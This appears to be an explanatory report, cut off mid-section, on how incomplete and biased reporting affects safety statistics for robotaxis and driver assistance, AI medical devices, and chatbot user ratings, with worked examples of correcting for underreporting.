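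## Crash reports for driver assistance and robotaxis

Companies in the United States have had to report crashes involving automated cars since 2021. Their reports cover far more crashes than the news does, but carmakers never learn of many crashes in which a private owner was using driver assistance. Robotaxi companies learn of nearly all their own crashes, but researchers compare them with human drivers, who leave many crashes unreported.

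### What companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, requires crash reports under its Standing General Order, which it issued in 2021 and has since amended three times. The order applies only to the manufacturers, developers and operators it names, of which there were 106 in May 2026. Car owners and independent dealers do not have to report crashes.

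NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* distinguishes two kinds of technology. Level 2 driver assistance, such as Ford's BlueCruise, steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, handles the whole driving task under set conditions. For both, a crash counts only if the system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before impact. A crash therefore still counts if the driver switches the system off ten seconds before hitting a parked car. The window catches crashes just after a driver takes over, or while the driver is unsure who is in control.

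Whether the company must report it then depends on the outcome. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) gives the current triggers:

| Outcome | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital transport, airbag deployment, or a struck pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Tow-away, with none of the above | No report | Within 5 days |
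| Only property damage, probably over $1,000 | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Smaller damage, and the automated car struck something or was the only vehicle | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Smaller damage, and another vehicle struck the automated car | No report | No report |

NHTSA expects about 3,700 crash reports a year for driver assistance and about 5,400 for automated driving, although millions of cars have driver assistance and robotaxis serve only some cities. Nearly half of the automated-driving reports concern minor crashes that a carmaker would not have to report if the car had been using driver assistance instead. The totals therefore don't show which technology is more dangerous.

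The crash reports also lack a denominator, because companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far these drive. When several commenters asked for changes to the order in 2026, NHTSA declined to add a mileage requirement. It said the order was meant to give early warning of defects, not to support "apples-to-apples" scorecards, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates a company. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Other robotaxi companies publish little or none, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

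### Crashes the manufacturer never hears about

A company has to report a crash only if it has "notice" of it, so crashes it never hears about are missing from its reports. Notice can come from any source, including the car itself, a customer, a news story or a lawsuit, and the company must report the crash even if it hasn't verified the facts.

This matters most for driver assistance, because most of the cars are privately owned. The manufacturer has to learn both that the crash happened and that the system was on within the 30-second window. Some cars transmit both facts within minutes. Others transmit neither, so the manufacturer depends on owners, who may not contact it or may not mention the system. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer may report more crashes just because its cars have advanced telemetry, which transmits data automatically.

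Suppose that two manufacturers each have 100 reportable crashes. The first receives crash data from its cars and learns enough to report 90 of them. The second relies on customers, lawyers and the press. It hears of 30 crashes and learns that the driver-assistance system was on in 15 of them, so it files 15 reports. The first manufacturer's cars appear six times as dangerous, although both manufacturers had the same number of reportable crashes.

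Because the data are missing not at random (MNAR), the missing reports also change how severe the crashes look. If five of the second manufacturer's crashes were fatal and it learned of all five from the news, a third of its reports would describe a fatal crash, though only 5% of its crashes were fatal.

A manufacturer can take time to learn of even a fatal crash, and may hear of it from investigators before receiving a report from the car. In 2024, Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at highway speed in two fatal crashes, in San Antonio in February and in Philadelphia in March. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined both. In April, Ford said that it had recently learned of one of the crashes from the NTSB and had then informed NHTSA, according to Claims Journal's *Probe Underway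 of Fatal Crash Inolving Ford Mustang With Assisted Driver System* (2024).

The NTSB traced part of the problem to Ford's telemetry, which doesn't transmit direct signs of a crash such as airbag deployment. It also found that manufacturers differ in how many crashes they report and where they get their information. Ford's cars send data only if the owner consents, according to the NTSB's full account of the crashes, so coverage can vary between owners of the same model.

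If a manufacturer published the share of its cars that transmit crash data, an analyst could correct the manufacturer's crash counts with inverse probability weighting. If 80% of cars transmitted data, each transmitted crash would count as 1.25 crashes. This would work only if owners who consent to sharing data crash about as often as those who don't, and if the transmitted data reliably show both the crash and the use of driver assistance.

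The NTSB (2026) instead recommended to NHTSA that new cars with Level 2 systems notify the manufacturer of every crash that meets the order's criteria, and that their onboard recorders store whether the system was available and engaged. Cars already on the road would keep their current equipment, so reported crashes per car would probably rise as new cars replaced them.

### How the June 2025 amendment broke the series

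Until the third amendment took effect on June 16, 2025, companies had to report any crash of an automated car that caused property damage, however slight. They no longer have to report a crash with minor damage if another vehicle struck the automated car and no more serious reporting trigger applies. NHTSA designed this exception to remove the many reports of stationary cars that other drivers had bumped into.

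The change lowers the total and also skews it, because minor crashes drop out if the automated car was struck but stay in if it was the striking vehicle. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined 736 crashes from before the amendment. The automated car was the striking vehicle in 68 of them, or 9%. In 528 others, it wasn't the striking vehicle and the researchers judged the crash too minor for a police report. If all 528 had dropped out, the striking share would have risen to 33% with no change in how the cars drive. The real increase should be smaller, because some of the 528 would have stayed in, for example those that cost more than $1,000 or involved a cyclist.

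The amendment also reduced duplicates. Previously, the company that owned a robotaxi and the contractor that supplied its test drivers might both report the same crash, and companies filed repeated updates. Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents. Anyone who counts rows in the federal files will therefore see a drop after June 2025 that is unrelated to safety. Driver-assistance counts from before and after the change aren't directly comparable either, because a tow-away now triggers a report only for automated driving.

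Mengesha and colleagues found that robotaxi crashes per million miles fell between 2024 and 2025. The narrower rule applied for the last six and a half months of 2025, so it may explain part of that fall.

Waymo (2025) responded by dropping its comparison of crashes with any property damage or injury, which it had already called its least trustworthy. No data on human drivers follow the same uneven rule. Waymo expects its figures for injuries and airbag deployments to be unaffected because companies must still report all such crashes. But under NHTSA's summary of the rules, none of the reporting triggers seems to apply if a driver bumps a robotaxi, causes less than $1,000 of damage and suffers a minor injury that needs no hospital visit. Robotaxi companies may report such crashes anyway, but an analyst who extends an injury series past June 2025 should check whether they do.

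### Scaling up the human crashes

Robotaxis carry cameras and other sensors, and their operators risk penalties if they hide a crash. Human drivers often settle minor crashes between themselves. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives fear of higher insurance premiums as one reason. Data on human crashes usually come from police records, which miss many of these crashes, so comparing raw counts makes robotaxis look worse than they are.

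One correction estimates how many human crashes the police never heard about. If drivers leave a share u of their crashes unreported, the police record only 1 − u of them, and so

true crashes = police-reported crashes / (1 − u).

The usual values of u come from a NHTSA study of the costs of crashes by Blincoe and colleagues (2023). As cited by Waymo, it estimated that 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes with only property damage go unreported. The multipliers are then 1 / (1 − 0.32) = 1.47 for injury crashes and 1 / (1 − 0.60) = 2.5 for property damage. (One answer on Waymo's page gives 69.7% for property damage, which looks like a misprint but would raise the multiplier to 3.3.)

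This is inverse probability weighting with one weight for each class of crash. It assumes that the national share applies to the cities where robotaxis drive. Waymo acknowledges evidence that underreporting varies by place. It gives no confidence interval for the 32% because the estimate combines several sources, including insurance data and a telephone survey.

Waymo's driverless cars had fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark with or without the correction, though the correction widens the gap. Through June 2026, they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the benchmark of 3.77, which includes the 1.47 multiplier. Without the multiplier, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

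### Removing crashes that people would not report

Teoh and colleagues left the police data on human drivers unchanged and removed the robotaxi crashes that an ordinary driver wouldn't have reported. This also accounts for the expensive sensors on robotaxis, which can make a light bump cost thousands of dollars.

The three researchers began with the 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024. They excluded 239 that happened off public roads or during manual driving, or that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. Two more had descriptions too incomplete to judge, which left 736. The researchers then read the company's description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no costly sensors or company name. At least two researchers had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases.

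The answer was "yes" for 80 crashes, "maybe" for 79 and "no" for 577. Counting "maybe" as "yes", they kept 159, or 22%. They treated every airbag deployment as reportable, but some of their other rules required more judgment. They usually assumed that nobody would have called the police if someone complained of pain but left the scene. They gave a tow little weight when a damaged sensor could explain it.

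Only Waymo had published enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. Its driverless cars drove about 50 million miles and had 64 of the 159 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. This figure excludes freeways because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%.

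That interval covers chance variation in the number of crashes but not errors in the researchers' judgment. The table below shows how the result would have changed if they had kept fewer or more of the 372 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars.

| Waymo crashes kept | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "yes" | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| "Yes" and "maybe" (the published result) | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
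| Enough to match the human rate | 203 | 4.06 | Equal |
| All | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |

Waymo's cars would be no better than human drivers only if the researchers had misjudged 139 of the 308 crashes they marked "no". An error that large seems unlikely, but smaller errors could noticeably change the 68% figure.

The researchers checked their judgments against signs of police involvement in the reports, which they found in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the "no" crashes. Because there were so many "no" crashes, these percentages imply police involvement in about 180 of the 736, more than the 159 they kept. The totals therefore don't support the researchers' conclusion that their method was conservative, meaning that it probably kept too many crashes. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless crashes, about 83 involved the police, and its rate would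 be 59% lower than the human rate. However, police may attend a minor crash because it involves a robotaxi.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) made the same judgment with a language model and also kept more crashes. The model read the crash descriptions and applied a written version of the "reasonable person" test. It marked 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for Teoh and colleagues on a similar set. Scaling up Waymo's 64 crashes in proportion would make its crash rate about 61% lower than the human rate.

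Jang's software also revealed omissions in the descriptions. The software marked 47% of the crashes for which a separate field in the report named a police agency as not reportable, nearly always because the description never mentioned the police. The same happened with 18% of airbag deployments. Teoh and colleagues avoided the airbag problem by using the separate airbag field, but human readers can also miss a crash's severity if the company left it out of the description.

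Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but that figure is based on two crashes. Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in San Francisco than human drivers did, so the mix of cities could have distorted the overall comparison. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city changes the overall reduction only from 68% to 67%.

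### Waymo's figures beside the institute's

Waymo's latest figures cover more than five times as many driverless miles as the IIHS study:

| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2021 to December 2024 | Through June 2026 |
| Driverless miles | 50 million | 271 million |
| Police-reportable crashes | 1.28 vs 4.06 (68% lower) | Not given |
| Injury crashes | 0.28 vs 1.49 (81% lower) | 0.67 vs 3.77 (82% lower) |
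| Airbag deployments in any vehicle | Not given | 0.29 vs 1.61 (82% lower) |
| Serious injuries or deaths | Not given | 0.01 vs 0.21 (95% lower) |

All rates are crashes per million miles, with Waymo's cars first and human drivers second.

The two injury results are almost the same, although both underlying rates are more than twice as high in Waymo's analysis. Waymo counts every alleged injury and scales up the number of human crashes. Teoh and colleagues leave out injuries they thought too slight for a police report and don't scale up the human crashes. Each method moves both rates in the same direction, so similar ratios are plausible. But the studies aren't independent, because both use Waymo's own crash reports and mileage.

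In San Francisco, the ratios depend heavily on the human benchmark. The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers there, while Waymo uses 6.71. Dividing Waymo's figure by 1.47 to remove the underreporting correction still leaves about 4.6. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, because the IIHS study used the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo weights its benchmark toward the parts of the city where its cars drive most. If those parts are more dangerous than the suburbs, the IIHS benchmark was too low and the study understated Waymo's advantage in San Francisco. The benchmarks also cover different periods.

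Missing injury data make the IIHS injury result somewhat uncertain. Seven of the 64 Waymo crashes involved a nonfatal injury of unknown severity or had no clear record of whether anyone was hurt, and the researchers didn't include them in the 14 injury crashes. Counting all seven would make Waymo's injury rate about 72% lower than the human rate, rather than 81%.

Both studies also assume that Waymo reports its crashes. Waymo considers it highly unlikely that any crash with an injury or airbag deployment is missing, but no outside count confirms this. Companies don't always meet their legal duty to report crashes. Cruise, a former competitor, entered a consent order with NHTSA after failing to report fully on a crash in which its robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. But even without the 1.47 multiplier, Waymo's advantage in injury crashes would disappear only if the company had left out about three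 of every four.

The results also can't be extended to other companies. Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of the Cruise crashes in their sample to be police-reportable or possibly so, compared with 18% of Waymo's. That might mean Cruise had worse crashes or that it reported fewer trivial ones. Whichever is true, researchers can't calculate Cruise's crash rate without its mileage. If companies with good records are more willing to publish their mileage, the published rates will make the industry look safer than it is.

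### Why severe crashes are safer to compare

Comparisons of minor crashes depend too heavily on how many the police never heard about. This can be shown by applying the multipliers to the IIHS data. Waymo's 372 driverless crashes of every severity amount to 7.4 per million miles. The human rate depends on what one assumes about property-damage crashes:

| Property-damage crashes that drivers leave unreported | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo's 7.4 by comparison |
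|---|---|---|
| None (and no unreported injury crashes) | 4.1 | 83% higher |
| 60% | About 8.5 | About 12% lower |
| 69.7% | About 10.5 | About 29% lower |

The last two rows also scale up injury crashes by 1.47. Waymo would match human drivers if human drivers left about half of their property-damage crashes unreported. Since the 60% figure is a national estimate and cities differ, these data don't show whether Waymo or human drivers have fewer minor crashes.

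Waymo's crash data and the data on human drivers differ in what counts as a crash, so even an exact figure for unreported crashes wouldn't make them match. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. Waymo says nobody can yet estimate with much certainty how many such contacts human drivers have. People may forget or never notice them, so surveys would miss many.

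Figures for severe crashes are less sensitive to these problems. A deployed airbag is easy to define, and such a crash is hard to hide. An error in u, the unreported share, also changes the multiplier less when u is small. If u could be 10 percentage points higher or lower than estimated, the multiplier would range from 2.0 to 3.3 for property damage and from 1.28 to 1.72 for injuries. If drivers left only 5% of airbag crashes unreported, the multiplier would be 1.05, and an error of 5 points either way would put it between 1.00 and 1.11.

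Waymo applies no underreporting correction to its human-driver benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries. If those benchmarks are missing crashes, the comparison understates Waymo's advantage over human drivers.

Counting airbag deployments has another advantage over counting injuries, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, while an empty car can't have an injured occupant. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. In California, nearly half of Waymo's miles carry no passenger, as Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Some of the fall in injuries therefore comes from having fewer people on board. But the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%, so empty cars probably don't explain most of the reduction in injuries.

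Looking only at severe crashes leaves a smaller sample. Waymo's 95% reduction in serious injuries is based on about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Waymo relies on police reports to identify serious injuries and lists a case as unknown if it can't obtain the report. If two unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be about 91%.

Waymo has not yet driven enough miles for a reliable comparison of fatal crashes with human drivers, and it publishes no separate comparison for that reason. Human drivers in the IIHS study had 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million miles. A driver only as safe as the average human driver would have a one-in-three chance of covering 50 million miles without a fatal crash, so Waymo's record of none in the study is weak evidence about deaths.

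### Comparing crash types without mileage

Jang avoided the need for mileage by measuring what share of crashes fell into each type, so the study could include every company that reports to NHTSA. Jang assembled 2,450 incidents from 2021 to 2026 and compared the 828 from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes by human drivers. A language model sorted the descriptions into crash types.

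Jang used two tests to deal with different reporting thresholds. One kept only crashes with a clear injury, an airbag deployment or a tow, and the other was the "reasonable person" test. Jang accepted a difference between automated and human driving only if it appeared under both tests and several variants of them.

Two differences passed. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human-driven vehicles. The share of crashes involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large.

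The single-vehicle result is the firmer of the two. Jang checked the language model against coded fields in the reports. The model had found every single-vehicle crash but had also mislabeled some other crashes as single-vehicle, so correcting its errors would make the difference larger. Jang couldn't measure the model's accuracy on turning crashes this way because the fields don't show which way the vehicles were heading. Underreporting by human drivers may also make the measured single-vehicle difference too small. Someone who hits a pole with no witness can drive off, and if that happens often, police records understate the share of human crashes that involve one vehicle.

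A crash type's share of all crashes doesn't by itself show how often it happens. In Waymo's figures, front-to-rear collisions make up about 48% of its injury crashes, compared with about 17% in its human benchmark, even though Waymo has 48% fewer of them per mile. Their share is larger because the reductions in other types are even greater, with injury crashes at intersections down 96%. An analyst without the mileage data might have concluded that robotaxis were worse than human drivers at avoiding rear-end collisions.

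Jang got closer to a rate by using the collisions themselves to measure exposure. In every rear-end collision between two cars, one strikes the other, so across all human drivers, striking and being struck are equally common. If cars that drive more are also struck more, the number of times a fleet is struck can stand in for its mileage. Among the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. If robotaxis are struck more often because they brake abruptly, this ratio makes them look safer than they are. Jang found no sign that they were stationary more often than human-driven cars in such crashes, but that doesn't rule out hard braking while moving.

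Several other apparent differences came from how companies run their fleets. In 791 of the 2,450 incidents only the automated car needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did. Companies often collect a robotaxi that can't resume driving itself, even if it has little damage. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of a severe crash, reversing crashes appeared to make up 10.3 times as large a share of severe crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. Counting only tows of the other vehicle left no reversing crashes. Empty cars also explained about 42% of the difference in how often crashes caused injuries.

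The written accounts may also favor the companies that write them. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. The language model, given only the company's account, classified 7 of the 26 that way. Jang therefore used the contact points rather than the written accounts for the rear-end result.

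## Adverse event reports for medical AI devices

Medical devices that use AI include software that analyzes heart scans, laboratory instruments that identify bacteria, and apps that measure blood sugar. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes medical devices in the United States and collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving them. These reports often don't show whether the AI contributed to the event, whereas NHTSA's crash reports at least establish that an automated system was on shortly before the crash. The number of AI failures in medical devices would therefore remain unknown even if every event were reported.

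### Who reports to MAUDE

The FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). It receives more than two million a year, covering devices of every kind. FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* sets out who must report and who may:

| Who | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Must tell the FDA | Must tell the FDA | Must tell the FDA if a repeat would probably cause death or serious injury |
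| Importer | Must tell the FDA and the manufacturer | Must tell the FDA and the manufacturer | Must tell the manufacturer, on the same condition |
| Hospital, nursing home or outpatient facility | Must tell the FDA and the manufacturer | Must tell the manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | May tell the FDA |
| Health professional, patient or caregiver | May tell the FDA | May tell the FDA | May tell the FDA |

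Manufacturers must report an event if their device "may have" contributed to it, so a report is not evidence that the device was at fault. The FDA warns that nobody can use these reports alone to calculate how often an event happens, because many events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, and the reports don't show how often people use each device.

In March 2026 the FDA launched a new system for adverse event reports, and it planned to add MAUDE's device reports that May. According to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), the launch doesn't change what companies must report. The new system may make reports easier to search, but it can't fill in details missing from them.

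### Why the form suits hardware better than predictions

US regulators first developed this reporting system for hardware such as stents and hip implants. If a stent breaks, one patient's case is enough to show that something went wrong. One case may not be enough when a device makes predictions, as Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. If a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the device hasn't necessarily malfunctioned, because one in five such patients should be healthy.

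An error in a device's predicted probabilities is visible only across a group of patients. If the device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease and only 30 have it, its probabilities are clearly wrong, since about 80 should have had it. But the 70 healthy patients may have gone to different hospitals, and no single doctor would have seen enough cases to notice. A form that describes one event in one patient cannot record this kind of failure.

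Other problems also fall outside the definition of a malfunction. A tool may become less accurate when a hospital uses it on patients unlike those in its training data. Doctors may ignore a triage tool they find useless, and then nobody has a reason to file a report. Software may also produce a correct result but present it in a form that doctors misread.

The standard codes don't single out AI either. The international coding scheme for device problems has 27 broad categories, one of which covers all software, whether or not it uses AI. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reviewed databases around the world and found that most don't mark which devices use AI. The FDA keeps a separate list of those that do, but the researchers doubted whether some of the devices on it belonged there. They also tried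 to sort adverse event reports with language-processing software, but it wasn't accurate enough.

### Empty fields and a few dominant products

Babic and colleagues linked AI devices that the FDA had cleared from 2010 to 2023 to 943 MAUDE reports. They counted a field as missing if it was blank or marked "No information", and compared the results with reports on medical devices in general:

| Field | Missing for AI devices | Missing for devices in general |
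|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% may be a mistake, because the paper's counts for that field add up to 610 of the 943 reports, or 65%. Both figures are well above 43%.

Manufacturers may find some of these gaps hard to fill. DarioHealth, which sells a blood sugar monitor that works with a phone app, wrote in one report that the user had refused to help it investigate. In another report with missing details, the user had not replied to repeated messages.

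A completed field can also mislead. Only two of the 943 reports recorded a death, both of Dario users. One user's family said the death was unrelated to the device, and there was no sign that the device was involved in the other death. Another report recorded an injury after an analysis by the company HeartFlow wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent heart treatment. HeartFlow investigated and blamed a human analyst rather than its software.

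A bioMérieux instrument that identifies microorganisms accounts for 319 of the reports and Dario's monitor for 275, together 63% of the total. Four product codes, the FDA's labels for types of device, account for 82%. One company's customers or habits can therefore greatly affect the average for all AI devices. The higher rate of missing fields might be partly due to users of a consumer product not answering follow-up questions, rather than to anything about AI. The paper also states that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, which is inconsistent with its table.

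The number of reports doesn't show which products are most dangerous. Babic and colleagues suggest that the two leading manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting. A system for monitoring hospital patients remotely had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts, which could be fatal if it happened again.

Even the total number of events depends on how researchers match reports to devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found 489 events for 691 devices, about half as many as Babic and colleagues found, although its search ran until November 2024. The study matched reports by FDA authorization number, so it may have missed reports without a usable number.

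### Bounds on the share that involved AI

It can be hard to determine whether AI contributed to an injury, as with the TruDi Navigation System, which surgeons use. Two patients who had strokes sued, alleging that the system's AI had contributed to their injuries. The system's owner, Integra LifeSciences, replied that the FDA reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi at the time of the events. In *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, Reuters said it could not verify the allegations, and the FDA reports don't show whether the AI contributed.

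An analyst can allow for undecidable reports with worst-case bounds, which give a range as wide as the share of such reports. In the data from Babic and colleagues, 319 of the 943 reports concern bioMérieux's instrument. Most of these describe a misidentified microorganism, and many of the errors seem to come from gaps in the instrument's library of known profiles. The researchers found it hard to tell whether the instrument was responsible for a dangerous event. If all 319 are undecidable, the range is at least 34 percentage points wide, however the other 624 are classified.

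Suppose reviewers could classify all the other reports and found that AI had contributed to 125 of them, or 20%. The share of all 943 reports to which AI contributed would then be between 13% (125 reports), if it contributed to none of the undecidable ones, and 47% (444 reports), if it contributed to all of them. Dropping the undecidable reports would give 20%, which is correct only if AI contributed to the same share of those reports as of the rest.

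The range also depends on what counts as a contribution from AI. Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes a study of 266 MAUDE reports in which 82% involved problems with acquiring data for the AI. Another 11% involved problems with the device, including its algorithms. If bad input data don't count as an AI failure, AI contributed to at most 18% of the events. But software that accepts a blurred scan and returns a confident answer has arguably failed too. Counting data problems as AI failures could raise the upper bound as high as 100%.

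### Which undecidable reports are likely to involve AI

The undecidable reports are probably missing not at random (MNAR), because AI errors are harder to recognize than many hardware faults. A reporter can describe a cracked probe or a dead battery without knowing how the device works. A missed tumor may look like a doctor's error, and the report may not include the software's output. Reviewers will therefore rule out AI more easily in hardware cases and leave more of the AI cases undecided.

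Other reports also don't show whether AI caused the problem, but for reasons that make AI a less likely cause. A patient may complain about a strange blood sugar reading without mentioning that the test strip had expired, and at least one Dario user did use an expired strip. Some devices combine a small AI feature with a lot of hardware, so a vague report about them is more likely to concern the hardware.

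If an analyst can justify assuming that undecidable reports are at least as likely to involve AI as decidable ones, the range in the example narrows from 13–47% to 20–47%. Assuming instead that they are at most as likely narrows it to 13–20%. The first assumption seems more plausible for software that only reads scans, and the second for a consumer device that people often misuse.

Recalls give a little evidence that vague reports can hide serious problems. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices using MAUDE reports and safety notices from 18 European countries. Manufacturers had recalled 9 of the 18 devices with at least one problem coded as "insufficient information", compared with 34 of the other 885. After adjustment for other differences, the risk of recall was about three times as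 high, but the 95% credible interval ran from 0.90 to 12.87 times, so there may be no real difference. Recalls can also have causes unrelated to AI, such as the problems with batteries and lubricating grease in Lin and colleagues' list.

The true share could lie outside these bounds, which allow for reports that reviewers couldn't classify but not for reports they misclassified. If HeartFlow was wrong to blame its analyst, for example, a reviewer who relied on its account would count an AI failure as a human error.

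### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety

Most AI devices have no adverse event reports. Lin and colleagues found none for 655 of 691 devices (95%). Ren and colleagues used a newer and larger sample, in which 851 of 903 devices (94%) had no matching MAUDE report.

Lin and colleagues found no adverse event reports for 26 of the 40 devices that manufacturers had recalled. Ren and colleagues found none in MAUDE for 29 of 43 recalled devices, and the European notices covered only 7 of those 29. A device can therefore have a known problem but no adverse event reports. This doesn't prove that patients suffered unreported harm, because a manufacturer may discover a fault in its own tests.

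According to Kale and colleagues (2024), in *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, events can go unreported because people don't connect them with a device, don't know how to report them, or work in a culture of not reporting. Device manufacturers, like carmakers, also can't report events they never hear about.

Suppose a device reads 100,000 scans a year and misses serious disease in 500 of them, and that one miss in 1,000 is reported. The device would have a 61% chance of receiving no reports that year. If it missed only 50 cases, the chance would be 95%. Cutting misses tenfold therefore makes a year without reports only about 1.6 times as likely. A device that no hospital used would also have no reports.

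The same problem affects comparisons between older and newer devices. In Lin and colleagues' data, 7.1% of the devices cleared before 2021 had adverse event reports, compared with 2.0% of the later ones. The newer devices may be safer, but they have also had less time to cause harm.

### Counting uses and checking diagnoses

A registry that records every use of a device would supply the denominator missing from adverse event reports. The American College of Radiology has started one, called ASSESS-AI, to monitor how AI performs in real use. If participating hospitals record every scan that the software reads, researchers can calculate how often its output is wrong instead of only counting reported errors. The rates may not apply to other hospitals if the ones that join are unusually careful.

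*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a review of 1,469 patient visits at 16 clinics in Kenya where a language model advised staff. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final documentation. The known number of visits makes it possible to calculate a rate of harmful advice, 7.8%. Far fewer patients may have been harmed, since a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days.

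Hospitals can also compare a device's outputs with patients' later diagnoses. This would catch wrong probabilities that can't be detected from a single case, as well as gradual declines in accuracy. Researchers who tracked a risk model across the US Veterans Health Administration found that its false positives had increased over time.

Such comparisons also have missing data, because doctors usually do more tests on patients whom the software flags. Suppose that software flags 1,000 of 10,000 scans and that follow-up tests find disease in 400 of them. If nobody checks the other 9,000 patients, the software appears to have found every case. A hospital could instead have specialists re-examine 900 of the 9,000 unflagged scans, chosen at random. If they found 9 missed cases, each would stand for 10, giving an estimate of 90 missed cases. The software would then have found 400 of about 490 cases,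 or 82%. This method is inverse probability weighting, and the hospital knows the weights because it chose the sample. It still requires the specialists to recognize the disease.

A report would need more detail to show whether AI contributed to a particular event. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose that it include the software version, the input, the output and its stated uncertainty, and what the user did in response. The version matters because manufacturers often change their software after authorization. One study they cite found updates for 44.9% of AI devices in radiology, so a report with only the product's name may not identify the model that made the error.

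## Ratings and complaints that chatbot users choose to send

A chatbot company knows how much its chatbot is used, because every conversation passes through its servers, but it rarely learns whether an answer was any good. Most chatbots let users click a thumbs up or thumbs down under an answer. Few users do, and whether they click depends partly on what they thought of the answer. The ratings are therefore missing not at random (MNAR), and the share of ratings that are thumbs down can be far from the share of answers that are bad.

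### How few answers get a rating

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, counted the ratings that professional developers gave to a coding assistant used inside Google. They randomly sampled 372 developers who had made more than ten requests in nine weeks. These developers sent about 36,000 messages in 6,300 conversations and rated about 200 answers, or 0.6%. Only 2% of conversations contained a rating. Worst-case bounds on the failure rate would therefore be more than 99 percentage points apart.

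The researchers attributed there being so few ratings to developers' unwillingness to interrupt their work. They instead used a language model to label the tone of each message that developers sent after an answer. About 7% of all messages were negative and 1% positive, which gave more than 13 times as many signals as the thumbs ratings. The labels agreed with human readers in 75% of the cases they checked. But the method can't use the first message of a conversation, and a third of the conversations had only one message. For those conversations, it can't distinguish developers who were happy with the answer from those who gave up.

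Response rates can be much higher in a small trial than a company with millions of users can expect from a feedback button. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), 11 people used an AI agent for genetic analysis and sent 96 feedback forms for 111 conversations, or 86%. Each form covered a completed analysis, which could take several conversations, so the true response rate may have been higher.

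### Why people stay silent

Satisfied users have little reason to send positive feedback. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found it in only 1.25% of users' messages to chatbots, and explains that people often end the conversation once they have what they want. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also found that positive feedback was rare in two public collections of conversations, while negative feedback was frequent in later messages.

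People with no strong opinion are quieter still, at least when they rate music. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, asked 5,400 users of Yahoo's internet radio service how often they rated songs:

| Opinion of the song | Share who say they rate such songs "very often" |
|---|---|
| Hate | 78% |
| Don't like | 64% |
| Neutral | 37% |
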